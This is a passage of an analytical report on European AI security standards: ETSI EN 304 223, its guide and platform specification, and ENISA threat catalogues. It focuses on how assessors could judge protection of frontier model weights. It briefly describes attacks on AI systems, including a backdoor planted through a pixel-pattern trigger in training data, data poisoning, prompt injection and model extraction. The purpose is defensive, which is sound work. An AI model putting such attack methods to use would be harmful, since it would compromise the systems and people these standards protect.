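Principle 8 also recommends a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour, but provision 5.1.2-3 *requires* an audit trail covering the management of prompts. An assessor could reasonably treat the log as optional under Principle 8 and mandatory under provision 5.1.2-3.

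### Testing

Principle 9 requires Developers to ensure that every model, application or system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. It also requires System Operators to test before deployment, with the Developers' support. It sets no pass mark, so a model that did badly in its security tests would still meet the testing requirement, though its Developer might fail the separate requirement to build systems that withstand attack.

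The more specific provisions are recommendations. One is that Developers evaluate whether users can work out non-public aspects of a model or its training data from its outputs, which is the standard's most direct check for extraction, inversion and membership inference. Independent testing is also only recommended, so a developer can choose the tests, run them, judge the results itself and still conform. Self-assessment may be all a small company can afford, but it is less reassuring from a frontier developer under pressure to release a model before its competitors.

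The requirement for Developers also covers only what they release to System Operators or End-users. If a developer used a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, this requirement would not apply during that time, although other provisions, such as those on assets, would.

### After release: users, updates, monitoring and disposal

The deployment phase has one principle, which is mostly about communication. System Operators must tell End-users where and how their data will be used and stored, give them guidance on the system's limits, and inform them of security updates. Well-informed users are less likely to paste secrets into a chatbot or trust an answer that an attacker has manipulated. The standard recommends, but does not require, helping users during and after a security incident.

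Principle 11 requires Developers to supply security updates "where possible". The qualifier reflects how hard models can be to fix. A flaw in a model's behaviour may have no single faulty line of code to correct, and further training may fix one weakness while creating another. The standard therefore recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing its security again. A developer that skipped these tests would be ignoring a recommendation, and might also break the requirement to test every released model, depending on whether an updated model counts as a new release.

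For monitoring, the standard requires only that System Operators log system and user actions. Investigators can use these logs to reconstruct an attack afterwards. The logs can also reveal an attack in progress, such as a series of queries that looks like extraction, or a gradual change in the model's answers after it has learned from poisoned data, but only if somebody analyses them. The standard recommends this analysis but does not require it, so an operator can conform without reading its logs until something goes wrong. Monitoring the system's performance and internal states is also only recommended.

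Principle 13 addresses the risk that someone recovers data or a model from equipment or storage that its owner has finished with. Both of its provisions are requirements, and both are awkwardly worded. The first requires an organisation that transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model to "securely dispose of these assets". That makes sense for a seller who has handed everything over, but little sense for a company that shares ownership and still needs its copy.

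The second provision requires an organisation that retires a model or system to "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". It does not mention the model itself, although the title of the principle does, so a developer might argue that it could keep a retired model's weights indefinitely. The developer would still have to protect the weights if they were confidential, but an unused model is easy to neglect and could still be valuable to a thief.

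### Who decides how much is enough

Many provisions depend on words of degree. Assessments have to be "thorough", inventories "comprehensive", measures "appropriate" and protections "proportionate". Training content has to be reviewed "regularly", which, according to ETSI's guide, can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

EN 304 223 has no binding references, so no other document gives its undefined terms a firmer meaning. The publications that ETSI lists at the head of 11 of the 13 principles are only background reading. For example, the standard requires "secure software supply chain processes" but neither defines the phrase nor ties it to any particular set of processes.

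Provision 5.1.3-1.3 goes further and leaves some of the judgement to the company. System Operators have to apply controls to the risks they have identified, taking into account "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". ETSI's guide gives an example in which indirect prompt injection might be a high risk when a chatbot helps with recruitment and a low one when the same chatbot summarises internal documents. Companies normally manage risk this way, and spending the same amount on both uses would be wasteful.

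The approach works best when the company that accepts a risk also bears most of the loss. A shop whose chatbot fails will lose customers, but if somebody steals a frontier model and uses it to attack hospitals, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the developer's risk tolerance. The provision allows "a range of considerations", so a company may count harm to outsiders but does not have to. The provision also applies only to System Operators. A developer that serves its own model is also a System Operator, and its general duty as a Developer to "manage" risks has no minimum level.

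### The case for requirements stated as outcomes

A security requirement can prescribe a measure, such as encrypting every copy of the weights, or state an outcome, such as keeping outsiders from obtaining a usable copy. Most provisions in EN 304 223 name an activity, such as training staff or assessing risks, and don't specify its extent. Only a few state an outcome, and the clearest is the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks. Defenders of loosely worded baselines usually prefer outcomes, and their arguments for them are still the best defence of the standard's wording.

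One argument is that the organisations in scope vary widely. ETSI's guide gives examples ranging from a small shop with a customer chatbot to a technology company that sells access to its own model. A rule about isolated storage for weights would suit the technology company but not the shop, which uses someone else's model over the internet and has no weights to store. ETSI had already written a generic baseline for connected consumer devices. *Consumer IoT*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), attributes that standard's wide coverage to its generic character, which lets it apply to both smart watches and smart washing machines.

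Measures can also go out of date faster than a standards body can revise them. The UK government deleted one provision on staff awareness so that the Code would "remain relevant to technological changes", and moved its content to the guide. A prescribed measure can do harm once attackers learn to get round it, because a company may keep using it and assume that this is enough. If ETSI had required a particular filter against poisoned data, for instance, attackers would have known which filter to test their data against.

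Cost also matters. When the UK government asked organisations whether the draft Code would have financial implications for them, 62% of the 65 that answered said yes and 15% said no. Very few gave figures, so the size of the burden is unknown. Small companies would probably still ignore a voluntary standard full of expensive measures, and a baseline can't protect many systems if few companies adopt it. ETSI said it wanted the 2025 specification to set requirements that companies anywhere could put into practice.

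These are good reasons to let companies choose their own methods, but they do not justify also leaving the required result vague, as "proportionate protections" does. A rule might instead require that a skilled team, starting with an ordinary employee's account and working for a set number of weeks, fail to copy the weights. The developer could choose any defences, and an assessor could still check the result.

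A baseline for every organisation can hardly fix one result for all of them, but a document written only for frontier developers could.

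## ETSI's implementation guide, assessment method and supporting reports

The introduction to ETSI EN 304 223 refers readers to two companion documents, a guide with examples of how to carry out each provision and a specification for assessing whether a company has done so. The guide came out in May 2025, but the assessment specification still seems to be unpublished.

### The guide and its four example organisations

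The guide, TR 104 128, runs to 74 pages, against 16 for the standard. It grew out of the implementation guide that the UK government commissioned for its Code of Practice. In *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, Cadzow (2025), who chairs the ETSI committee, traces both the guide and the baseline to work led by the UK. The guide's British origin still shows in its 151 references, nearly a third of which lead to the NCSC or to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. A French company can follow most of this advice but will have to check its own regulator's guidance.

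All 72 provisions get the same treatment. ETSI quotes the provision, describes what could go wrong without it, proposes one or more measures, and then shows what each measure might look like at four kinds of organisation:

- **Chatbot app:** an organisation that builds a chatbot on someone else's language model, such as a large enterprise, a small shop, a hospital or a local council.
- **Fraud detection:** a mid-size software company that takes an openly available model, trains it further on more data and hosts the result.
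- **LLM provider:** a technology company that develops a new large language model (LLM) for text, audio and images and sells access to it through an API.
- **Open-access LLM:** a small organisation that develops a language model for a special purpose, such as legal work, and plans to release it openly.

The LLM provider comes closest to a frontier developer, but its entries are often among the least detailed. For many provisions, ETSI advises it to take an approach similar to the fraud detection company's. That is reasonable for a vulnerability disclosure policy or a cloud contract, where the two companies need much the same thing, but less so for protection against theft. The fraud detection company started from a model that anyone could download, whereas the LLM provider may hold weights that a well-funded attacker would spend months trying to copy.

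The examples also include some of the figures the standard lacks. In one, the chatbot's owner fixes critical vulnerabilities in outside components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30. Another suggests giving users at least a month's notice of a model update. These periods are only illustrations, but a customer could copy them into a contract.

The guide is a Technical Report, so it contains no requirements, and ETSI says that companies can meet the provisions in other ways. It also does not tell an assessor what to check. ETSI hopes that it will inform test plans and future certification programmes, but says that how to verify conformity is outside the guide's scope.

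### From the weights provision to a set of measures

EN 304 223 requires "proportionate protections" for confidential weights. Under this provision, ETSI names intellectual property theft among the risks but proposes no measures specific to weights. It refers readers to the entry on sensitive data, whose three measures are encryption, access control and monitoring.

| Example | Encryption | Access control | Monitoring |
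| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot app | Encrypt stored chat logs and connections with users | Least privilege for the data that the chatbot looks things up in | Alerts on access to that data |
| Fraud detection | Encrypt stored transactions with AES-256, and connections with TLS 1.3 | Training data and environments open only to essential staff and approved automated processes | Alerts on access to data, weights and configuration files |
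| LLM provider | Encrypt model files and training data with "industry-standard" algorithms; encrypt transfers | Same as fraud detection | Similar to fraud detection |
| Open-access LLM | Encrypt training data and transfers | Same as fraud detection | Alerts on many failed access attempts and on high-volume downloads |

For the fraud detection company, ETSI names AES-256, a strong encryption method for stored data, and TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts connections. Oddly, it names neither version for the LLM provider.

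These measures are sensible, because an encrypted file is useless to a thief without the key. But the LLM provider's entry omits where to keep the key and who may use it. A model also cannot ordinarily run on encrypted weights, so the developer's machines have to decrypt them at some point, and encryption "at rest and in transit" does not protect them then.

The alert on high-volume downloads is probably the most useful measure in the table against weight theft, because weight files are very large. ETSI suggests it only for the small organisation that plans to give its model away, but an LLM provider would also benefit from using it.

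ETSI's most specific advice on weights appears under the provision on tracking assets and controlling versions. Citing US government advice, ETSI suggests that the LLM provider keep its weights in "protected and isolated storage using a separate dedicated enclave". An enclave is a part of a system with its own, stricter defences. The entry on the weights provision does not refer to this passage, so someone who looks up only that provision will miss it.

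The guide is firmer on access control than the standard, which arguably lets a company stop at identifying appropriate measures. In the guide, ETSI advises companies to implement role-based access, in which a person's job determines what they can access, and to extend it to research environments. At the fraud detection company, for example, data scientists can access the training data, and only machine learning engineers can tune the model. The LLM provider should do the same.

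Suppose two frontier developers follow all of this. Both encrypt their weights, assign access by role and log every access. At one, 300 engineers can load the decrypted weights because each has a job that plausibly requires it, while at the other only five can. The guide restricts access to "essential team members", and both companies would claim to have done that. Nothing in the guide would let an assessor settle whether 300 is too many.

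### The missing assessment specification

TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)*, might settle it. The standard describes TS 104 216 in the present tense, as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions. But in January 2026, a month after ETSI published the standard, the public-sector news service Wired-Gov reported that TS 104 216 was still in development. There is no sign of a published version or public draft since then. Its test cases, acceptable evidence and possible verdicts are therefore unknown, as is whether developers will be able to assess themselves. ETSI lists it only as an informative reference, so a company can claim conformity with the standard without using it.

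TS 104 216 will allow self-assessment if it follows the pattern of TS 103 701, the assessment specification for ETSI's baseline for connected consumer devices, EN 303 645. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, TS 103 701 gives manufacturers, developers and suppliers a method for assessing their own products, and Germany's BSI has said that it makes test results comparable.

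The device standard also comes with a form, which ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) reproduces. The form lists each provision, marks it as mandatory or recommended, and states any condition for it to apply. A rule about passwords, for example, applies only if people or machines can use passwords to log in. The form also has spaces to record whether the product supports each provision and to give details. EN 304 223 has no such form but would benefit from one, because an assessor of a frontier developer would want to know at the start which weights the company treats as confidential and which provisions it considers inapplicable.

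A form won't help much with assessing whether protection is "proportionate", though. A tester can try a default password on a smart doorbell and get a clear result in a few minutes. To test whether weights are protected proportionately, TS 104 216 would have to define how much protection is enough for each kind of company. The standard deliberately leaves that open, so an assessment method that defined it would in effect add a requirement.

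Another ETSI committee, which deals with testing methods, has published a more general specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI, 2026). ETSI argues that one-off audits are no longer enough for AI systems that change through updates and retraining, and presents the specification as a method for automated, ongoing assessment of quality, safety, security, transparency and governance. The method should suit facts that software can read from a system, such as whether encryption is on or which accounts opened a file, but somebody still has to decide which facts would amount to adequate security.

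### Requirements for the machines that run the model

TS 104 033, the platform specification that reproduces the device form, came out in May 2026. It sets requirements for "AI computing platforms", meaning the servers, specialised chips (accelerators) and supporting software on which models are trained and run, mainly in data centres. ETSI wrote it for the designers of these platforms. A frontier developer that designs its own servers could apply the specification directly, while one that rents computing capacity could include it in its contracts.

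The 2026 specification builds on ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), a Group Report from the old industry group. ETSI (2023) described the report's aim as protecting models and data in storage and in use. The 2026 specification turns some of the report's advice into requirements. It also adopts the report's threat analysis unchanged, which is now more than three years old. For details of several mechanisms, including encryption and accelerator isolation, it refers designers to the report.

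Several of the requirements are more exact than almost anything in EN 304 223:

- Designers must ensure that external physical interfaces, such as the debugging connectors known as JTAG ports, no longer work after manufacture. Someone with physical access to a server might otherwise use one to read data from a chip.
- Accounts with root privilege, which have full control of a machine, must not be open to remote access.
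- The platform must have secure boot, which checks at startup that the software is genuine.
- Only parties that the platform has identified, authenticated and authorised may reach its resources.

For models in storage and in transit, ETSI requires the platform to "assure the confidentiality of models and datasets", without a qualifier such as "proportionate". The measures for doing this are mostly recommendations. For example, each customer on a shared platform should manage its own encryption keys, and the platform should support hardware-bound decryption, in which only a machine with a designated accelerator can decrypt the model. ETSI intends this method mainly for models that run on devices outside the developer's premises, but it would also be valuable in a data centre, because a thief who copied the encrypted weights would still need a designated accelerator to decrypt them.

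For models in use, the platform must provide "secure and isolated environments" and separate customers who share an accelerator. ETSI recommends hardware over software for this isolation but does not require it. It also only recommends protecting the connection between a server's main processor and its accelerators. This is a serious weakness for frontier model security, because the weights normally cross that connection when the model loads.

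The rules on detection are weaker. The specification only recommends intrusion detection, network traffic monitoring and detection of queries meant to steal a model. It does require logs of events involving AI models and data. The service that stores AI logs must be able to restrict even administrators, because an insider who copied the weights could otherwise erase the traces.

One requirement is that platforms that train models must be able to resume training after a fault or an attack, which means saving intermediate states. These saved states add to the copies of the weights that someone could steal.

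### Confidential computing: protecting weights in use

Someone with full control of an ordinary server can usually read whatever is in its memory, including weights that the server has decrypted in order to run the model. Confidential computing tries to prevent this with protected areas in the hardware that the operating system cannot look into. ETSI describes how to join one such area on the main processor to another on the accelerator:

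1. An administrator requests a protected environment, and the management software checks the administrator's permission and the available capacity.
2. The protected area on the main processor measures its resources and surroundings, which typically means taking fingerprints of the software, and sets up its side.
3. It asks the accelerator to do the same and to return its measurements.
4. The processor's side verifies those measurements. This step is called attestation.
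5. If the security policy requires it, the two sides agree on a secret key with which to encrypt the traffic between them.

According to ETSI, only the owner of the finished environment can then use it. The administrators of the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) cannot. This would help against a disloyal administrator or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. It is the most direct protection for weights in use in any of these ETSI documents.

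But none of it is mandatory, because the description is in annexes that ETSI labels informative. According to the change history, ETSI moved a clause from the main text to the annex on security components in January 2026, and replaced "shall" with "should" there in March. A platform that isolates models in some other way can therefore conform.

The arrangement also protects an owner from the people who run the machines, which works well for a customer of a cloud company. But a frontier developer with its own data centre is both the owner and the operator. Some of its employees have to act as the owner, and the specification does not require, for instance, that two of them agree before anyone opens the environment or exports the weights.

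ANSSI is cautious about confidential computing in general. It advises making the decryption of sensitive data depend cryptographically on attestation, so that a machine that fails the check never receives the key. ETSI's steps include the check but don't cover releasing a key to the weights. ANSSI also found a lack of mature software that combines attestation with key release, and concluded that confidential computing is "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system". A developer would still have to control who can change the software inside the protected environment, since that software handles the weights in readable form.

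### How the platform specification relates to the baseline

ETSI (2026) presented the specification as aligned with the baseline, EN 304 223, and as support for compliance with laws including the AI Act. The alignment is looser than that, because the specification says only that the platform "should" support the baseline's requirements. An annex maps provisions of the baseline to clauses of the specification, for example linking the protection of sensitive data to the clauses on protecting models and data in storage, in transit and in use.

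The annex leaves out the provision on model weights, which seems to fit those same clauses best. This looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice. ETSI treats the platform as a System Operator, and the weights provision applies to Developers, which could explain the omission, but the annex includes two other provisions that apply only to Developers. The omission doesn't change how a platform works, but an assessor who used the annex to decide what counts as evidence for each provision would find nothing for model weights.

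### The committee's other documents

ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) supplies a common vocabulary. Cadzow recalls that there was no common understanding of what counts as an attack on AI when ETSI's old industry group began. Agreed terms help assessors describe the same weakness in the same way, but do not indicate how serious it is.

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) is more practical. It covers testing approaches, "test oracles" (ways of deciding whether a test has passed) and criteria for how much testing is enough. The report deals with machine learning components on their own and leaves out tests of how they work with the rest of a system, according to a list of standards from KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus. That limits its use against weight theft, because weights can be stolen without attacking the model itself.

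ETSI's report on ordinary security controls, TR 104 030, should be more useful here, although its title does not mention weights. According to Cadzow, it applies the Critical Security Controls, a widely used list of general security measures, to AI products and services. EN 304 223 has no such list. The guide also cites a report on measuring and auditing these controls. An assessor could use both reports for a reasonable check of a developer's general security, but the standard does not require this.

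Two reports concern where data and models come from. The first is a Technical Report that ETSI published in January 2025 with the same title as its *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021). Its subject is mainly relevant to poisoned or altered data. The second, on the traceability of models, is more relevant to theft, though only after it has happened. ETSI cites it in the guide next to a suggestion that developers of open-access models use watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model or its outputs. A frontier developer might use a watermark to show that a model on somebody else's server is a stolen copy.

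The platform specification offers another aid to tracing, a "bill of materials" that records a model's training data, structure and other components. ETSI warns that this record could help someone plan an attack, and advises keeping its sensitive entries private.

The committee also compared its work with the AI Act in TR 104 065, a mapping and gap analysis (ETSI, 2025). Cadzow says that the baseline "maps to most of the requirements" in the Act. Such a mapping shows that the two texts deal with the same subject, but a company could still breach the Act while following the baseline. Cadzow also notes that ETSI had not been invited to work on the Commission's standardisation request for the Act, and that this affects the report "to some extent".

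arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, an entry in an online catalogue of software quality standards, lists a forthcoming report, TR 104 159, that will apply the standard to generative AI. The report could bring the examples closer to frontier models.

### What an assessor can check today

Two ETSI documents, EN 304 223 and the platform specification TS 104 033, currently set requirements relevant to assessing a frontier developer. Neither contains test procedures, so the checks below are only plausible examples.

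| Requirement | Document | Possible check | What remains to be judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | EN 304 223 | Read it on the company's website | Whether it is "clear and accessible" |
| Release hashes of shared model components | EN 304 223 | Recalculate the hash from the file | Very little |
| Disable external physical interfaces | TS 104 033 | Connect a device to a sample of servers | Whether the sample is large enough |
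| Prohibit remote root access | TS 104 033 | Try to log in | Very little |
| Keep models confidential in storage and in transit | TS 104 033 | Inspect stored files and capture network traffic | Whether the encryption and the control of keys are good enough |
| Run models in isolated environments | TS 104 033 | Try to reach a model from another account | How skilled the tester should be, and how long to try |
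| Put proportionate protections in place for confidential weights | EN 304 223 | Compare the measures with the company's own risk analysis | Almost everything |

The checks with the clearest answers concern single features of a machine or a website, and a developer could pass all of them and still lose its weights to an employee with legitimate access. The assessor has the least basis for judging the most important question, which is whether the whole arrangement would prevent theft of the weights.

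Assessors can still do useful work with these documents if they write their own test plan, including how many people may access the decrypted weights and what kind of attacker the tests imitate. Unless ETSI has released its assessment method, any certificate against EN 304 223 depends on such a plan. A customer offered a certificate should ask to see the plan.

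## ENISA's descriptions of threats to AI

An assessor writing a test plan for a frontier developer needs a list of things that could go wrong. ENISA has published a catalogue of threats to AI systems, a yearly report on cyberattacks in the EU and, in July 2026, a note on the security problems that frontier models create. Only the catalogue describes threats to models in detail, and it dates from December 2020.

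### The 2020 threat landscape

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) was the agency's first threat landscape for AI, meaning a survey of the ways attackers or accidents could harm AI systems. Later guidance was intended to build on it. A working group of 15 experts from universities, public bodies and companies such as Airbus and Mastercard supported the work, with ETSI as an observer. None of the experts worked for a major AI developer.

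The document shows its age. Its examples include driverless cars, surveillance cameras and chatbots that handle credit card data, and it has no entry for prompt injection. The method has aged better. ENISA follows five steps:

1. Decide which security properties the system should have. The main ones are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it works when people need it). ENISA adds others, including safety, robustness and transparency.
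2. Survey the system and its connections. ENISA does this by dividing the life of an AI system into 12 stages.
3. Identify the assets, meaning anything of value that needs protection.
4. Identify the threats, by asking how each asset could lose one of the desired properties.
5. Identify vulnerabilities, usually by checking whether known attacks would work against the system. ENISA mostly left this step for later, because the answer depends on the particular system.

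The 12 stages are business goal definition, data ingestion, data exploration, data pre-processing, feature selection, model selection or building, model training, model tuning, transfer learning (further training of an existing model), model deployment, model maintenance and business understanding. Some fit a frontier model poorly. In feature selection, for example, a data scientist picks the most informative columns of a table, a step that ENISA notes recent deep learning often skips. None of the stages covers the disposal of a model, which is a separate phase in EN 304 223.

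ENISA sorts the assets into six groups: data (10 entries), models (11), actors (8), processes (13), environment and tools (16) and artefacts (14). Artefacts include access control lists and model architectures. Actors are the people and companies involved, such as data scientists and cloud providers, so the list includes both the model and the engineers who could leak it. An annex defines each asset and links it to one or more stages.

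ENISA separately lists seven types of threat actor: cybercriminals, company insiders, states and the groups they sponsor, terrorists, hacktivists, unskilled attackers who use other people's scripts, and competitors. ENISA says the list is not ordered by how likely they are to attack.

ENISA counts 74 threats in eight categories. The annex that describes them has 96 entries because some threats appear in more than one category. For example, a developer can corrupt a dataset by accident, or an attacker can do it on purpose.

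| Category | Entries | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nefarious activity or abuse | 39 | Data poisoning |
| Unintentional damage | 19 | Developers expose a model by mistake |
| Failures or malfunctions | 15 | Missing documentation |
| Legal | 9 | A supplier breaks its service contract |
| Eavesdropping, interception or hijacking | 5 | Model disclosure |
| Physical attacks | 5 | Sabotage of equipment |
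| Outages | 2 | A network goes down |
| Disasters | 2 | Flood or fire |

Each entry gives a short description, the properties at risk and the affected assets. In the entry on backdoors, an attacker adds an image with a certain pixel pattern, labelled "policeman", to the training data of a surveillance system. The attacker later walks past the camera with a gun, wearing a T-shirt with that pattern, and no alarm goes off. For this threat, ENISA lists integrity as the property at risk and data as the affected asset. Charts in two further annexes map assets and threats to the 12 stages.

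### Where a stolen model fits

ENISA's closest entry for an intruder copying a model's weights is "Model Disclosure", which it describes in one sentence as the leaking of information about a model's internal parameters and other settings. The property at risk is confidentiality and the affected asset is the model.

The entry belongs to the category of eavesdropping, interception and hijacking, which ENISA defines as listening to, interrupting or taking over somebody else's communication. Capturing weights as they move between data centres fits that definition. Copying them from storage fits better under nefarious activity, a category whose definition includes the aim to steal, but none of that category's 39 entries plainly describes it. ENISA has an entry called "Data theft" that covers data in storage as well as in transit, but it has no equivalent for models.

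Four other entries cover parts of the problem:

| Entry | What it covers | Property at risk | Affected asset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Disclosure | Leaked parameters and settings | Confidentiality | Model |
| ML model confidentiality | Exploiting a model to make it leak information about its parameters or performance | Confidentiality | Model |
| Elevation-of-Privilege | Exploiting a model to obtain its parameters or find out what data it was trained on | Confidentiality, availability | Model, data |
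| Insider threat | Designers or developers deliberately expose data and models | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Actors |
| Misconfiguration or mishandling of AI system | Designers or developers expose data and models by mistake | Confidentiality | Actors |

The top two entries in this table are the only ones of the 96 that list confidentiality as the sole property at risk and the model as the sole affected asset. The insider entry may matter more for weight theft than either, because an employee with legitimate access does not have to break in. But ENISA lists the affected asset for that entry as "Actors", so anyone searching the annex for threats to models would miss it.

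The lifecycle stages ENISA assigns to these assets are also slightly too narrow. It links "model parameters" only to training, and "trained models" to training and transfer learning. Taken literally, this would mean the weights stop being an asset once the model is in service, which is when copies of them reach the most machines. The more general entry "Model" also covers deployment and maintenance, and is surely the better guide.

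ENISA does not estimate how likely a disclosure is, leaving that to future studies of particular sectors. It also does not indicate what skill, money or time an attacker would need. It describes state attackers as generally advanced and script users as generally unskilled, but does not link either group to this entry.

ENISA also has rules for working out which properties besides confidentiality may suffer. A loss of confidentiality may also affect transparency, explainability and the protection of personal data. The link with transparency is odd, since outsiders learn more about a model when it leaks. Safety may suffer only when a system loses integrity or availability, so the rules don't treat the theft of a model as a safety risk.

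This makes sense for a driverless car, whose passengers are in danger when the model fails but not when somebody copies it. It doesn't work for a frontier model, because a stolen copy still runs and the danger comes from what the thief does with it. An assessor who relied on these rules would treat weight theft as a commercial loss. This is probably the most serious way the 2020 method is out of date.

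ENISA also limits the catalogue to threats specific to AI. It covers threats to cloud infrastructure only briefly and says readers should use the catalogue alongside its other threat landscapes, which address those threats. An assessor concerned with weight theft needs both the catalogue and those landscapes.

### The yearly record of attacks

The *ENISA Threat Landscape* is a yearly report on past attacks. It usually covers July to June, according to ENISA's *Cyber Threats* page. Gooding reports in *ENISA’s 2025 Threat Landscape* that the 2025 edition covers July 2024 to June 2025. The 2026 edition, published in September, covers the calendar year 2025. Both editions therefore include the first half of 2025 and neither covers any of 2026, so a change in a percentage between them is not a year-on-year change.

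*ENISA Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026) draws its incidents from many sources, including online forums and the leak sites where criminals name their victims and publish stolen files. ENISA used AI to a limited extent to collect and process the data, and experts checked the results. The contributors it thanks include Europol and groups through which car makers, airlines and internet domain registries share information about attacks, but no such group for AI developers.

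In the 2026 edition, attempts to overload a service made up 51.3% of the recorded activity and unauthorised access 39.5%. By motive, 57.3% of the incidents were ideological, 29.3% financial and 5.9% espionage by state-linked groups. The two breakdowns cover the same incidents, but they don't show how much of the unauthorised access was espionage.

The 5.9% figure does not measure the risk that states pose to a frontier developer. It is a share of incidents, so an afternoon's disruption of a council website may count as much as the theft of a ministry's files. Spies also try to avoid detection and have no reason to publicise their thefts on a leak site, so the true share is probably higher. The report covers attacks on EU member states and organisations based in the EU, but most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so it might not count a theft from one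 of them.

ENISA reports that vulnerability exploitation accounts for 60.4% of unauthorised access, and phishing for 77.8% of social engineering. A developer has to close these ordinary routes into its systems as well as the ones specific to AI.

Both editions treat AI mainly as a tool for attackers. Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* quotes the 2025 edition as linking AI to over 80% of phishing emails between September 2024 and February 2025. The attackers mostly used consumer-grade tools, according to ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU with AI-driven phishing*. In the 2026 edition, ENISA reports that criminals, state-linked groups and spreaders of disinformation continued to build AI into their operations. Its later report on the state of cybersecurity in the EU, published in November 2026, kept this emphasis and described AI as a multiplier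 of threats, as quoted in Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'ye yönelik siber tehdit seviyesi yüksek kalmaya devam ediyor*.

AI appears less often as a target. Gooding highlights the 2025 edition's warnings about the AI software supply chain, and Security Affairs mentions model poisoning. Both threats involve tampering rather than theft. ENISA mentions no attacks on model developers or thefts of weights in its summary of events in 2025. The five sectors it analyses individually are public administration, business services, transport, manufacturing and finance.

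This is weak evidence that no weight theft took place. A yearly summary leaves out individual cases, a developer might never notice that someone had copied its weights, and one that did notice would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

### ENISA's July 2026 note on frontier AI

*ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026) is mainly about how quickly attackers can now exploit software flaws. ENISA wrote it for national authorities, EU policymakers, defenders and service providers, so it is less relevant to a frontier developer than its title suggests.

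According to ENISA, the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack has fallen from years to months, and may now be hours or even minutes. ENISA cites industry research in which attackers could exploit a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its disclosure, and took a median of 72 minutes to go from breaking in to copying data out. Attackers may sometimes have a working method before a fix exists. One company told ENISA that it had about 80 catalogued vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. With tools based on frontier AI, the number then rose to about 500 a day.

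ENISA draws "seven structural challenges" from its assessments, and then lists eight:

- Organisations approve fixes too slowly. A committee that authorises changes cannot meet in the few minutes available, but automatic fixes may break systems.
- Finding flaws has become cheap, so reports arrive faster than many organisations can deal with them.
- Old systems and backlogs of unfixed flaws become riskier, because AI speeds up the analysis of unfamiliar code.
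- Somebody has to check AI-written fixes for new flaws. Minor flaws also need attention, because attackers can combine several of them into a working attack.
- A published fix can reveal the flaw that it repairs, and attackers can use this before everyone has installed it.
- Software makers can build in security throughout development, so that fewer flaws arise in the first place.
- AI-generated reports have overwhelmed volunteers who maintain open-source software. The widely used program curl closed its reporting programme in January 2026, although the quality of such reports has since improved.
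- Attackers can compromise a supplier and arrive inside a network through a trusted update. They then only have to move around and copy data.

The point about building in security describes an opportunity more than a challenge, which may explain the miscount.

ENISA's note does not discuss the theft of model weights. It has recommendations for the European level, national authorities and defenders, but no separate list for model developers. It does suggest that developers train their models to propose secure code and to be "structurally constrained", meaning something stronger than a guardrail. Both suggestions concern what a model does for its users.

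Two other passages are of little help in specifying how to secure a model. ENISA proposes EU-wide benchmarks for the "security evaluation of advanced AI models", but these would test how well a model can find and exploit flaws in other systems, not whether its own weights are protected. A footnote on Article 55 mentions cybersecurity measures across the model's lifecycle but doesn't name any.

Much of ENISA's general advice to defenders still applies to a frontier developer. ENISA tells defenders to assume that an attacker is already inside, divide their networks into separate zones and cut detection times to under ten minutes. It also cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that in 75% of breaches the logs contained signs that should have raised the alarm, but these were scattered across different tools and nobody acted on them. EN 304 223 is weak on this point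 because it requires operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them. Weight files are large and may take longer to copy than the data in a typical breach, but a developer that checked its logs once a week would probably still discover a theft long after it was over.

ENISA also expects openly available models to match the abilities of the latest frontier models within 9 to 12 months. If so, keeping a model's weights secret delays attackers' access to those abilities by at most a year. Software makers need this time to find and fix their flaws before attackers have the same tools, and each month matters more as exploitation times shrink. ENISA does not conclude either that the delay is valuable or that it is too short to justify strict protection.

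### What a specification writer can take from the taxonomy

A writer of a security specification can use the 2020 catalogue as a checklist. It covers much more than the three attacks that EN 304 223 gives as examples. A developer that went through ENISA's entries would also have to consider leaked parameters, disloyal or careless employees, and cloud providers.

Some entries also describe problems that are easy to overlook. Many organisations give access to groups instead of individuals, and a group can belong to other groups. ENISA points out that this nesting makes inherited permissions hard to check, so untrusted sources may gain the right to change a dataset. The same could happen with weights. If an administrator adds a testing team's 200-member group to a group that can read the weights, the access list will show only one new line.

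Shared names also help a developer and an assessor be sure they mean the same threat, but the catalogue's terms are less reliable than its coverage. Its asset list describes the weights under "model parameters", "training parameters" and "trained models". ENISA uses "elevation of privilege" for extracting information from a model, although the term normally means gaining more rights on a computer than one should have. A specification writer would do better to use the catalogue's coverage but define the terms afresh.

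The catalogue lists no measures against the threats. ENISA called for a "toolbox" of such measures in the catalogue's conclusions and published its first list of controls for machine learning a year later.

It doesn't rank the threats either. Model disclosure has the same kind of entry as dependence on a single supplier, which ENISA admits may not be a cybersecurity threat. The yearly figures can't show how high weight theft should rank, and a developer might take the lack of recorded cases as a reason to spend little on preventing it. ENISA warned about such reasoning in a 2020 passage on data protection, noting that companies that treat security purely as an economic question may accept very high risks because they assume incidents are unlikely.

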